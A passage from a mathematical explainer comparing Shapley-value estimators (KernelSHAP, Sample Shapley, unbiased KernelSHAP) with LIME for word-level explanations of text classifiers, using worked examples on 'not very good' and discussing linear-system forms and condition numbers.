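Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published this equivalence in 1988, in work on cooperative games. Lundberg and Lee reached it by asking which weights, loss and penalty would make LIME's solution satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They found that this weight (up to a constant factor that doesn't change the solution), squared error and no penalty would do so. They came across the earlier result while preparing their paper and credited it in a footnote.

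The weight formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text. An infinite weight on these texts would force the linear model to match their outputs exactly, and the constraint has the same effect.

"Not very good" is short enough to solve by hand. Six coalitions remain after we leave out the empty and full texts. Each has weight 1/6, because $\binom{3}{1} \cdot 1 \cdot 2$ and $\binom{3}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot 1$ both equal 6. Since the weights are equal, we can drop them.

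| Words present | Row (not, very, good) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| very | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| good | 0, 0, 1 | 4 |
| not, very | 1, 1, 0 | −1 |
| not, good | 1, 0, 1 | −3 |
| very, good | 0, 1, 1 | 5 |

Each word is present in three rows, and each pair of words in one. The matrix $Z^\top Z$ therefore has 3 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. The right-hand side, $Z^\top y$, adds up the outputs of the rows that contain each word. For "not" that is −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, for "very" it is 0 − 1 + 5 = 4, and for "good" it is 4 − 3 + 5 = 6. A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ takes care of the constraint:

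$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \phi_{\text{not}} \\ \phi_{\text{very}} \\ \phi_{\text{good}} \end{pmatrix} + \mu \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -5 \\ 4 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \phi_{\text{not}} + \phi_{\text{very}} + \phi_{\text{good}} = -2.$$

Adding the three equations gives 5 × (−2) + 3$\mu$ = 5, so $\mu$ = 5. In each equation, twice the word's score plus the total of −2 plus $\mu$ equals the right-hand side, so twice the score equals the right-hand side minus 3. The scores are therefore (−5 − 3)/2 = −4, (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 and (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5, the same as the averages over the six orders. Without the constraint, the same rows would give −3, 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 1 instead of −2.

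### Where the weights come from

The reason this works for any text is easiest to see by comparing two words, $i$ and $j$. Take $v(\emptyset) = 0$ for simplicity. Subtracting the equation for $j$ from the equation for $i$ removes the multiplier, the other words' scores and every coalition that contains both words. What remains is

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = n \sum_{T} w(|T|+1)\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\right],$$

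where $T$ runs over the sets of other words. The factor $n$ appears because the coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$ have a total weight of $1/n$.

The subset formula for the Shapley value leads to the same expression. Let $T$ have $t$ words. In $\phi_i$, the output $v(T \cup \{i\})$ is the result of adding $i$ to $T$ and has weight $t!(n-t-1)!/n!$. In $\phi_j$, it is the starting point for adding $j$, so it has a minus sign, with weight $(t+1)!(n-t-2)!/n!$. Its weight in $\phi_i - \phi_j$ is therefore the sum of the two weights, $t!(n-t-2)!/(n-1)!$, which equals $n\,w(t+1)$. The regression and the Shapley formula give the same difference between any two words' scores and the same total, so they give the same score for every word.

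The difference formula compares "good" with "very" by putting each into the same surroundings and averaging the differences in output. Alone, "good" gives 4 and "very" gives 0, a difference of 4. Next to "not", they give −3 and −1, a difference of −2. The average is 1, which is the difference between their scores of 1.5 and 0.5. A longer text has more possible surroundings, and every size of $T$ from 0 to $n-2$ has the same total weight.

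Individual coalitions have very different weights. In a 10-word text, a one-word coalition has a weight of 1/90 and a five-word coalition has a weight of 1/6,300. But there are only ten one-word coalitions and 252 five-word coalitions, so the total weights for the two sizes are closer, at 1/9 and 1/25.

### Drawing coalitions at random

The full regression needs all $2^n$ outputs, so by itself it saves no model runs. KernelSHAP instead runs the model on a random sample of coalitions. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes a way to draw this sample without listing every coalition. The program first draws a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, and then draws $s$ words at random. In a 50-word text, about 23% of the draws have only one word present or only one missing. Because the draws already follow the weights, each draw counts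 equally in the fit, and a coalition drawn twice counts twice.

For $m$ drawn coalitions, let $\hat A$ be the average of $zz^\top$ and $\hat b$ the average of $z\,[v(z) - v(\emptyset)]$. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution as

$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right),$$

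where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The fraction is the correction that makes the scores add up to the right total, so KernelSHAP satisfies efficiency in every run.

Suppose three draws from "not very good" give "not", "good" and "very good", with outputs of −1, 4 and 5. "Very good" affects the score for "not" even though it doesn't contain that word. If "very" and "good" together are worth 5 and all three scores total −2, "not" must be worth −7. The output for "not" alone implies −1, and least squares gives a score between the two, −4. "Good" gets 4, and "very" gets the remainder, −2. A fourth draw, "not good", changes the scores to −4.6 for "not", −0.2 for "very" and 2.8 for "good".

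Two draws could have been enough to determine the scores here, since the constraint leaves only two of them free. A text of $n$ words needs at least $n-1$ different coalitions, or the equations have infinitely many solutions. Captum's default of 50 samples therefore cannot determine the scores of a 200-token review without a further rule for choosing among the solutions. One such rule is a lasso penalty, which Covert and Lee note the SHAP package offers.

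According to Olsen and Jullum, the SHAP package also includes the most heavily weighted coalitions without sampling them when the budget allows. It includes every coalition of size 1 and $n-1$ if the budget is large enough for random draws to hit each of them once on average. It then does the same for sizes 2 and $n-2$, and so on, and samples from the remaining sizes. With 10 features, the budget must be at least 52 coalitions to include the first pair of sizes and 268 to include the first two pairs. By the same rule, the first pair requires a budget of about 440 coalitions for a 50-word text and 2,340 for a 200-word review. If the budget exceeds the number of coalitions, the code lists them all, as *RelShap* (2026) points out, and the scores are exact.

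### How this differs from walking through orders

Olsen and Jullum prefer KernelSHAP to methods based on orders because every model output contributes to every score. Lundberg and Lee compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features, and found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls for the same accuracy. But the order-based method they tested drew separate samples for each feature, which takes about twice as many calls as sharing orders across features, and their KernelSHAP used a lasso penalty, which helps when most features have no effect.

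Mayer and Wüthrich made a closer comparison in *Shapley Values*. They used an artificial model with 10 features and improved both methods in the same way, by pairing each draw with its opposite. An order gave a more precise estimate than a coalition but took 10 times as many model calls. KernelSHAP was more precise per call.

Sample Shapley, which adds words in random orders, has an advantage over KernelSHAP when parts of a text do not interact. Suppose a review has two sentences and the output is the sum of an amount for each. In any order, the contributions of the first sentence's words add up to exactly that sentence's amount, whichever words of the second sentence are already there. Every run of Sample Shapley therefore gives each sentence the correct total. Mayer and Wüthrich show that KernelSHAP does not guarantee this. Its constraint applies only to the total for the whole text, so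 errors in one sentence's scores can affect the other's.

### The unbiased variant

Sample Shapley is unbiased for any number of orders, but KernelSHAP multiplies the inverse of a random matrix $\hat A$ by a random estimate of $b$, and the expected value of that product is hard to work out. Covert and Lee's *unbiased KernelSHAP* replaces $\hat A$ with its expected value $A$ and estimates only $b$ from the sample. $A$ is easy to compute because $\hat A$ depends only on which coalitions the program draws, not on the model. The diagonal entries of $A$ are always 1/2, the chance that a given word is present, and for three words the others are 1/6. The scores are then a linear function of an unbiased estimate, so they are also unbiased.

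Covert and Lee tested the unbiased version of KernelSHAP by explaining 100 predictions on each of four data sets, none of them text. By their figures, it needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples as the original to reach the same error. The original's bias was close to zero, and nearly all of its error was random variation.

Using the exact matrix can make the scores less accurate. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever "good" is present and 0 otherwise, and the program draws only the texts "not" and "good". The original KernelSHAP correctly gives "not" 0 and "good" 1, then gives "very" 0 because the scores must total 1. The unbiased version gives "good" 1.33 and the other two words −0.17 each. "Good" was present in one of the two draws, as expected, but "not" and "very" never appeared beside it, though each should appear in a third of the draws that contain "good". Using the sampled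 matrix corrects for this, while using the exact matrix does not. For any additive model, the original gives exact scores once it has enough different coalitions, while the unbiased version still has sampling error.

The variant is easier to analyse, though, and *Adalina* (2026) bounds the number of calls it needs. For a 50-word text with outputs between 0 and 1, about 2.3 million calls guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the square root of the sum of squared errors is below 0.05. According to Musco and Witter (2024), no strong guarantee of this kind existed for the original KernelSHAP when they first submitted *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, but later work has supplied one.

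Mayer and Wüthrich settled two questions that Covert and Lee had left open. They showed that the original KernelSHAP cannot be strictly unbiased, because there is always some chance that the drawn coalitions do not determine a unique solution, and that its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, as Sample Shapley's does. They also derived a formula for the standard error, which matched the actual spread over 1,000 runs from 256 draws upwards. This was an easy test, though, because their example had only four features, which gives 14 coalitions to draw from.

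### Why LIME's coefficients are not Shapley values

We can compare two words by the same subtraction in any regression whose weights depend only on how many words are present. So in LIME too, the difference between two coefficients is a weighted average of $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})$, apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty. The Shapley value gives every size of $T$ the same total weight. With LIME's default settings, the total weight for each size is largest when about two thirds of the words are present, and it falls towards zero for nearly empty and nearly complete texts.

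LIME's coefficients for "not very good" would approach the following values with a very large sample, the default bandwidth and no limit on the number of words.

| | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0 | 1.66 |
| not | −4 | −4.69 |
| very | 0.5 | 1.64 |
| good | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| **Prediction for the full phrase** | **−2** | **−0.33** |

LIME ranks "very" above "good" because it weights two-word texts about 3.2 times as much as one-word texts. "Very" gives the higher output when each word is paired with "not", and that comparison outweighs the one between the two words alone. At a bandwidth above about 0.32, "good" would rank higher. The linear model also doesn't match the output for the full phrase, because LIME doesn't constrain it to. LIME's three word scores add up to −1.98, which is close to the correct total only because of the numbers chosen for this example. Drawing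 more texts would not bring any of these scores closer to the Shapley values.

The two methods agree for a model that adds up a separate amount for each word present, but their scores can diverge as more words interact. If a model outputs 1 only when $p$ particular words are all present, each of those words has a Shapley value of $1/p$. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that, in a long text and with a large bandwidth, LIME gives each word about $6/((p+1)(p+2))$. Both formulas give 1/2 for two words, but for five words the Shapley value is 0.20 and the LIME score is about 0.14.

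Whether the Shapley weights are better depends on the purpose. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, when either symptom alone would have given a score of 5. The most common answer was closer to the Shapley values (1 and 1) than to LIME's coefficients. But the Shapley value was designed for dividing up a total. A user who wants to predict how deleting a few words changes the output has reason to give more weight to nearly complete texts, as LIME's distance weights are meant to do.

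## Can Sample Shapley be written as a linear system?

Sample Shapley contains no regression. It puts words back in random orders and averages the changes in output. Tang and colleagues nevertheless wrote that a linear system can describe it, as one can describe LIME. They started from a simplified LIME, without the distance weights or the penalty on complexity. In matrix form, it looks for word scores $w$ that satisfy

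$$Zw = y,$$

where each row of the design matrix $Z$ marks the words present in one text and $y$ holds the model's outputs for those texts. They likened noise in the outputs to a standard topic in linear algebra, perturbation analysis, which studies how far a solution moves when the data change slightly. In a single sentence, they added that "a similar linear system" also covers Shapley-based methods, with Sample Shapley as the example. They gave no derivation, and LIME's system is the only one they analysed.

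A direct calculation from the definition of Sample Shapley fills that gap and gives several linear forms. Those that reproduce Sample Shapley exactly are simpler than LIME's equation, while the form most like LIME's equation gives different scores.

### Three meanings of "linear"

A method can be linear in one of these senses without being linear in the others:

- *Linear in the outputs.* Each score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, with weights that do not depend on the outputs.
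- *A system of equations.* The scores are unknowns, and the method finds them by solving linear equations.
- *A linear model of the text.* The scores predict the output for any coalition as a constant plus one amount for each word present.

None of these requires a linear classifier. The subset formula is linear in the classifier's outputs even when the effect of "not" depends on whether "good" is present. Covert and Lee use this linearity for value functions with a random component, such as the random inputs that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used to fill in missing features. Computing Shapley values from outputs averaged over the random component gives the same result as computing them for each draw and then averaging.

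LIME always fits a linear model of the text, but its coefficients are not always linear in the outputs of the model it explains. For a given set of altered texts, its ridge regression gives coefficients that are linear in those outputs. When the lasso first picks the $K$ words that may have a score, however, its choice depends on the outputs. Adding the outputs of a second model can change which words it picks, so the complete procedure is no longer linear in the outputs.

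### A fixed matrix times the outputs

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write Shapley values and several related scores as a matrix product. List the outputs for all $2^n$ coalitions in a vector $\mathbf{v}$. The scores are then $\phi = A\mathbf{v}$, where $A$ has one row per word and one column per coalition. For exact Shapley values, the entry for word $i$ and coalition $S$ is

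$$A_{iS} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!} & \text{if } i \in S, \\[2ex] -\dfrac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

This is the subset formula with its terms sorted by coalition. Each output has a positive weight in the scores of the words that are present and a negative weight in the scores of those that are absent. Here is $A$ for the three-word phrase, multiplied by 6 to avoid fractions, with the outputs underneath.

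| | none | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| very | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| good | −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Output** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −3 | 5 | −2 |

Multiplying the row for "not" by the outputs and adding up the results gives −24, which divided by 6 is the score of −4. Every row adds up to zero, so every word gets a score of zero if the model's output is constant. The efficiency property in matrix form is that every column also adds up to zero, except the first and the last, which add up to −1 and 1 after the division by 6.

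Other methods use the same vector with a different matrix. Deleting one word at a time puts a 1 in the column for the full text and a −1 in the column for the text without that word. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value from the study of voting, gives every coalition a weight of either $1/2^{n-1}$ or $-1/2^{n-1}$. Lin and colleagues do not specify LIME's entries because they depend on the weighting, the penalty and the intercept.

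Sample Shapley replaces $A$ with an estimate $\hat A$. In each order, a word's contribution is the output just after it arrives minus the output just before. So for $m$ orders,

$$\hat A_{iS} = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\#\{\text{orders in which } i \text{ completes } S\} - \#\{\text{orders in which } i \text{ arrives right after } S\}\Big].$$

Take the three orders from the earlier example: "good, not, very", then "not, good, very", then "very, good, not". Multiplied by 3, the matrix is

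| | none | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| very | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| good | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying by the outputs gives −15, 2 and 7, and dividing by 3 gives the estimates of −5, 0.67 and 2.33. The column for "not, very" is empty because none of the three orders passes through that coalition. In a long text, nearly all columns are empty. With 25 orders of a 50-word text, at most 1,227 of about $10^{15}$ columns have a non-zero entry.

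When $S$ contains word $i$, $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders begin with the words of $S$, with $i$ last among them. When $S$ does not contain $i$, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the orders begin with the words of $S$ followed immediately by $i$. The average of $\hat A$ over all possible samples is therefore $A$.

Once the program has drawn its orders, Sample Shapley is exactly linear in the outputs, and the weights are the same for every model. The one exception is a program that stops based on the spread of the contributions, because the number of orders, and therefore $\hat A$, then depends on the outputs.

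Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, write both random-order and regression estimators with the same formula, a linear transformation of weighted sums of sampled outputs. For random orders, the transformation leaves the sums unchanged. For the regression, it subtracts the average over the words, rescales the result, and adds an equal share of the total to each word's score. They conclude that the regression is in essence another kind of direct sampling. This is true of unbiased KernelSHAP. The original KernelSHAP's scores are also linear in the outputs for a given draw of coalitions, but its transformation varies from run to run.

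### One order as a triangular system

A matrix product leaves nothing to solve. Equations with the scores as unknowns appear in a single order, $o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n$. Require the scores of the first $k$ words to add up to the output for those words, minus the output for the empty text:

$$x_{o_1} + \dots + x_{o_k} = v(\{o_1, \dots, o_k\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n.$$

For the order "not, very, good", this gives

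$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{not}} \\ x_{\text{very}} \\ x_{\text{good}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first equation gives "not" a score of −1. The second then gives "very" a score of 0, and the third gives "good" a score of −1. The solution (−1, 0, −1) lists the words' marginal contributions for this order. Every order works the same way, because subtracting each equation from the next leaves one word's score on the left and its marginal contribution on the right.

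This system is probably the closest match to what Tang and colleagues had in mind. As in their equation for LIME, the rows mark which words are present and the right-hand side comes from the model's outputs. But LIME usually has many more altered texts than words, so no set of scores satisfies all its equations. Here the texts are nested and give $n$ equations for $n$ unknowns, so the scores satisfy every equation.

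The solution is also a linear model of the text. It gives the correct output for every coalition along the order but can be far off for other coalitions. For example, the scores (−1, 0, −1) predict an output of −1 for "good" alone, but the true output is 4.

Sample Shapley solves one such system for each of its $m$ orders and averages the solutions. Subtracting neighbouring outputs solves each system, so a program doesn't need to set up the matrices.

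### The average as a least-squares solution

Averaging can itself be a least-squares problem. Let $d_k$ be the list of the words' contributions in order $k$, and look for a single list of scores $\phi$ that equals all of them at once:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I \\ I \\ \vdots \\ I \end{pmatrix} \phi = \begin{pmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2 \\ \vdots \\ d_m \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the $n \times n$ identity matrix. The contributions differ between orders, so in general no $\phi$ satisfies every equation. Least squares multiplies both sides by the transpose of the stacked matrix, which gives $m\phi = d_1 + \dots + d_m$. The solution is the average of the contributions, which is the Sample Shapley estimate.

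In the three-order sample, "not" contributes −7, −1 and −7. The squared errors add up to 24 for a score of −5 and to 27 for the true value of −4, so least squares picks −5, the mean of the three contributions. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) uses the same property of the mean for the exact value. If each coalition has the probability that the Shapley formula assigns to it, a player's Shapley value is the number with the smallest expected squared distance from that player's marginal contributions.

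So Sample Shapley solves a linear system by least squares, but the matrix contains no information about the text, the model or the orders. Its condition number is always 1, the lowest possible, and the equations for one word do not involve any other word. Any average can be written in this form. Runs differ only in the right-hand side, where each entry is the difference between two outputs.

Faigle and Grabisch also prove that every value linear in the outputs is the solution of some least-squares problem. They prove the general case in one line, by noting that a linear rule $f(v)$ is the $x$ that minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $f(v)$. The fact that a method can be written as least squares is therefore no evidence that it behaves like LIME. A 2019 version of the paper restricts the main result to rules that give each player exactly its own amount when the game is additive.

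One can also write a linear system that must be solved to get the Shapley values. In *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, Stern and Tettenhorst (2017) treat the coalitions as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ by one player. For each player, they look for a function on the corners that changes by the player's marginal contribution along the edges where that player joins, and stays the same along all others. An exact solution exists for every player only if the game is additive. Otherwise they take the least-squares solution, and its value at the full coalition is the player's Shapley value. In the example, the function for "not" is 0 for the empty text, −2.5 for "not" alone and −4 for the full phrase.

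This requires solving for $2^n$ unknowns per word, so it is only of theoretical interest, but it shows that the choice of system is partly arbitrary. Stern and Tettenhorst show that the edges can have unequal weights. As long as the weights treat all players alike, the value at the full coalition stays the same, while the values at other corners can change. Many different systems therefore give the same scores, so a stability measure for one system doesn't necessarily describe the scores.

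### Why stacking the partial sums fails

Solving the triangular systems together by least squares, instead of solving them separately and averaging the solutions, does not give Shapley values except in very short texts. The combined system would put all their equations into a single tall matrix and constrain the scores to have the right total. The resulting equation would look just like LIME's.

This follows from how often each coalition appears when the stack includes all $n!$ orders. A coalition of $s$ words lies on the path of an order if those words come first, which happens in $s!\,(n-s)!$ orders, or $n!/\binom{n}{s}$. Unweighted least squares on the stack therefore gives each coalition a weight proportional to $1/\binom{n}{s}$. The KernelSHAP weight $w(s)$, which does lead to the Shapley value, is smaller by a factor of $s(n-s)$. For three words, this factor is 2 for both coalition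 sizes, so it doesn't change the solution. For four words, it is 3, 4 and 3 for coalitions of one, two and three words, so the two solutions generally differ.

The closed-form solution confirms that no coincidence can rescue it. For weights $p_s$ that depend only on the size of the coalition, Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, give the least-squares scores as

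$$x_i = \frac{v(N)}{n} + \sum_{S \ni i} \rho_s \frac{v(S)}{s} - \sum_{S \not\ni i} \rho_s \frac{v(S)}{n-s},$$

with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and sums over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The constants $\rho_s$ are proportional to $s(n-s)p_s$, and no two sets of constants give the same scores for every game. The Shapley value has $\rho_s = 1/\binom{n}{s}$. Inserting the weights of the stacked system gives

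$$\rho_s = \frac{6\,s(n-s)}{n(n+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

In a three-word text, the first fraction is 1 for both coalition sizes. In a four-word text, it is 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 for coalitions of one, two and three words. In longer texts, medium-sized coalitions get too much weight, and nearly empty and nearly complete ones get too little.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if all three words of the idiom "not half bad" are present and 0 otherwise. For the text "not half bad overall", the Shapley values are 1/3 for each word of the idiom and 0 for "overall". The stacked system gives 0.325 to each word of the idiom and 0.025 to "overall". This violates the null-player axiom, because "overall" never changes the output.

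The stacked system is closer to LIME than to Sample Shapley. LIME's public code draws the number of deleted words uniformly, so before any distance weighting it gives each coalition a weight proportional to $1/\binom{n}{s}$, as the stacked system does. The difference between two words' scores depends only on these weights, as the earlier comparison of LIME with KernelSHAP showed. With enough altered texts, a LIME without distance weights or a penalty, which is the version Tang and colleagues wrote down, would therefore rank the words exactly as the stacked system does, and its scores could differ only by a constant added to every word.

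Dividing the weight of each equation by $s(n-s)$ corrects the stacked system and turns it into the KernelSHAP regression. The solution is then the Shapley value if all the orders are included, but with a sample of orders it still isn't the Sample Shapley estimate. For the three orders above, the stacked system gives −4.73 for "not", 0.18 for "very" and 2.55 for "good", whereas averaging the separate solutions gives −5, 0.67 and 2.33. The reweighting doesn't change these numbers, because $s(n-s)$ is constant for three words.

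### The exact value as both a regression and a product

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proves in Theorem 2.1 that the regression and the matrix product are two ways of writing one formula. The scores must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so each score is an equal share of that total, $\alpha = (v(N) - v(\emptyset))/n$, plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, and the theorem solves for them.

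Let $\tilde Z$ be the design matrix for all coalitions except the empty and the full one, with each row multiplied by $\sqrt{n\,w(s)}$. Let $\tilde b$ hold the values $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$, multiplied by the same factors. Let $Q$ be an $n \times (n-1)$ matrix whose columns have length 1, are perpendicular to each other, and each add up to zero. With $U = \tilde Z Q$ and $b_\lambda = \tilde b - \lambda \tilde Z \mathbf{1}$ for any number $\lambda$, the theorem states that

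$$\phi = Q\,\arg\min_x \|Ux - b_\lambda\|^2 + \alpha\mathbf{1} = Q\,U^\top b_\lambda + \alpha\mathbf{1}.$$

The second equality holds because least squares solves a system with the matrix $U^\top U$, which is the identity here, so the solution is $U^\top b_\lambda$. Musco and Witter had already removed the constraint in a similar way. The theorem adds the explicit product and the free choice of $\lambda$. This choice doesn't change the exact scores but can change estimates from a sample.

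For "not very good", the theorem reduces to a short calculation. For each word, adding up the outputs of the one-word and two-word texts that contain it gives −5, 4 and 6, as in the KernelSHAP example. Multiplying these sums by the squared factor $n\,w(s)$, which is 1/2, gives −2.5, 2 and 3. Subtracting their mean of 0.83 gives −3.33, 1.17 and 2.17, and adding the equal share of −0.67 gives −4, 0.5 and 1.5.

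Each side of the equation leads to a family of estimators. One family samples rows of the regression and solves the smaller problem, as KernelSHAP does, and the other samples terms of the product $U^\top b_\lambda$ and adds them up, as unbiased KernelSHAP does. Apart from the model calls, the work for $m$ sampled coalitions grows with $mn$ for the product and $mn^2$ for the regression.

Sample Shapley estimates the same quantity but belongs to neither family. The product adds the output for a coalition, with equal weight, to the score of every word present and subtracts it, with equal weight, from the score of every word absent. Sample Shapley adds the output only to the score of the word that joined last and subtracts it only from the score of the word that joins next. The two agree on average because each word present is equally likely to have joined last and each absent word is equally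 likely to join next.

### What the scores leave out

The Shapley value turns $2^n$ outputs into $n$ scores, or about $10^{15}$ outputs into 50 scores for a 50-word text. Many different models must therefore have the same scores. According to *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (Kleinberg and Weiss, 1985), two games have the same Shapley value if and only if their difference lies in the *null space*, the set of games for which every player's value is zero.

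This set is very large. With $v(\emptyset) = 0$, the games on $n$ players form a space of $2^n - 1$ dimensions (*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, 2026). The scores account for $n$ of those dimensions, since an additive model can produce any list of scores. The null space has the remaining $2^n - 1 - n$ dimensions, which is 4 for three words and 1,013 for ten.

Games in the null space are easy to construct. If a model outputs 1 when all the words of a set $T$ are present and 0 otherwise, each word in $T$ has a Shapley value of $1/|T|$. A model that adds $1/|T|$ for each word of $T$ that is present has the same scores. Subtracting one from the other gives a game in which every word scores zero. There is one such game for each set of two or more words, and together they span the null space. *Games with identical Shapley values* (Béal, Manea and colleagues) discusses several other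 sets of games that span it, and calls the search for all games with given Shapley values the "inverse problem".

Adding multiples of these games to the outputs for "not very good" gives other models with the same explanation.

| Words present | Original model | Additive model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −4 | −6 |
| very | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| good | 4 | 1.5 | −1 |
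| not, very | −1 | −3.5 | −6 |
| not, good | −3 | −2.5 | −3 |
| very, good | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| not, very, good | −2 | −2 | −2 |

All three models give "not" −4, "very" 0.5 and "good" 1.5. In the original model, "not" reverses the effect of "good". The additive model adds a fixed amount for each word, so it cannot represent negation. In the third model, "good" by itself is unfavourable. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far a real classifier's outputs could differ in this way, but smaller differences are still possible.

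The contributions that Sample Shapley computes before averaging differ between these models. "Not" contributes −1 or −7 in the original model, −4 in every order in the additive model, and −6 or −2 in the third. The standard deviations are 3, 0 and 2. Reporting the standard deviations next to the scores shows the user which words' contributions depend on context, and requires no extra model calls.

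## What does the condition number reveal about stability?

Tang and colleagues judged LIME's stability by its condition number, which measures how much a linear system can magnify errors in its data. Alan Turing introduced the concept in 1948, in a study of rounding errors. The condition number of a matrix $A$ is

$$\kappa(A) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}(A)}{\sigma_{\min}(A)},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values. They are the largest and smallest factors by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The lowest possible value of $\kappa$ is 1, for a matrix that stretches every vector equally.

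### From errors in the data to errors in the scores

Suppose $Ax = b$, and an error $\delta b$ in the data changes the solution by $\delta x$. Subtracting the two systems leaves $A\,\delta x = \delta b$. The matrix stretches $\delta x$ by at least $\sigma_{\min}$, so $\|\delta x\| \le \|\delta b\|/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. It stretches $x$ by at most $\sigma_{\max}$, so $\|b\| \le \sigma_{\max}\|x\|$. Multiplying the two inequalities and rearranging gives

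$$\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|} \le \kappa(A)\,\frac{\|\delta b\|}{\|b\|}.$$

With a condition number of 10, a 1% error in the data can cause an error of at most 10% in the solution. The same argument works for least squares if the denominator uses the fitted values $Ax$ instead of $b$.

For example, take 100 altered texts in which "very" and "good" nearly always occur together. Both are present in 49 texts, both are missing from another 49, and each is present without the other in one text. The model outputs 2 for both words, 1 for either word alone and 0 for neither. The least-squares equations, divided by 50, are

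$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.98 \\ 0.98 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{very}} \\ x_{\text{good}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.98 \\ 1.98 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both scores are 1. Now suppose the model outputs 2 for "very" alone and 0 for "good" alone. The right-hand side becomes (2.00, 1.96), a change of about 1%, but the scores become 2 and 0, a change of 100%. This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by 1.98 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.02, so its condition number is 99. The texts determine the sum of the two scores well, but only two of the 100 texts contain any information about how to split it.

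The bound describes the worst case. If the right-hand side had instead changed to (2.00, 2.00), also a change of about 1%, both scores would have risen by only 1%.

The matrix in this example is $Z^\top Z$, up to a constant factor, where $Z$ is the design matrix with 100 rows and two columns. The singular values of $Z$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$, so the condition number of $Z$ is the square root of 99, or about 9.9. Comparing a condition number with a threshold therefore requires knowing which of the two matrices it describes.

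### Sample Shapley has more than one condition number

The stacked-identity form of Sample Shapley has a condition number of 1. For the triangular matrix of a single order, a direct calculation gives

$$\kappa = \frac{\cos\frac{\pi}{2n+1}}{\sin\frac{\pi}{4n+2}} \approx \frac{4n}{\pi},$$

which is 26 for 20 words. The scores are the same either way.

Both values are correct, but they refer to different data. Suppose the output rises evenly from 0 to 1 as 20 words are added, so each word contributes 0.05. If the outputs are off by 0.01, alternately too high and too low, the contributions after the first alternate between 0.03 and 0.07. In the triangular system, the data are the outputs. They changed by 1.7% and the resulting contributions by 39%, a magnification of about 23, which is close to the maximum of 26. In the stacked-identity form, the data are the contributions, which had changed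 by 39% before they were averaged. Its condition number of 1 leaves out the subtraction of neighbouring outputs, which magnified the error.

The smallest singular value of the triangular matrix is always above 1/2, so the absolute error in the contributions is never more than twice the error in the outputs, however long the text is, when both are measured as vector lengths. The condition number still grows with the length of the text because the outputs become large compared with the scores of single words.

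Neither condition number depends on how many orders the program samples, so neither can measure the sampling error, which is the main reason two runs of Sample Shapley disagree.

### KernelSHAP and the total of the scores

Musco and Witter work out $Z^\top Z$ for the full KernelSHAP regression, with each row of $Z$ multiplied by the square root of its weight. Its off-diagonal entries all have the same value $c$, and its diagonal entries are larger by $1/n$, so

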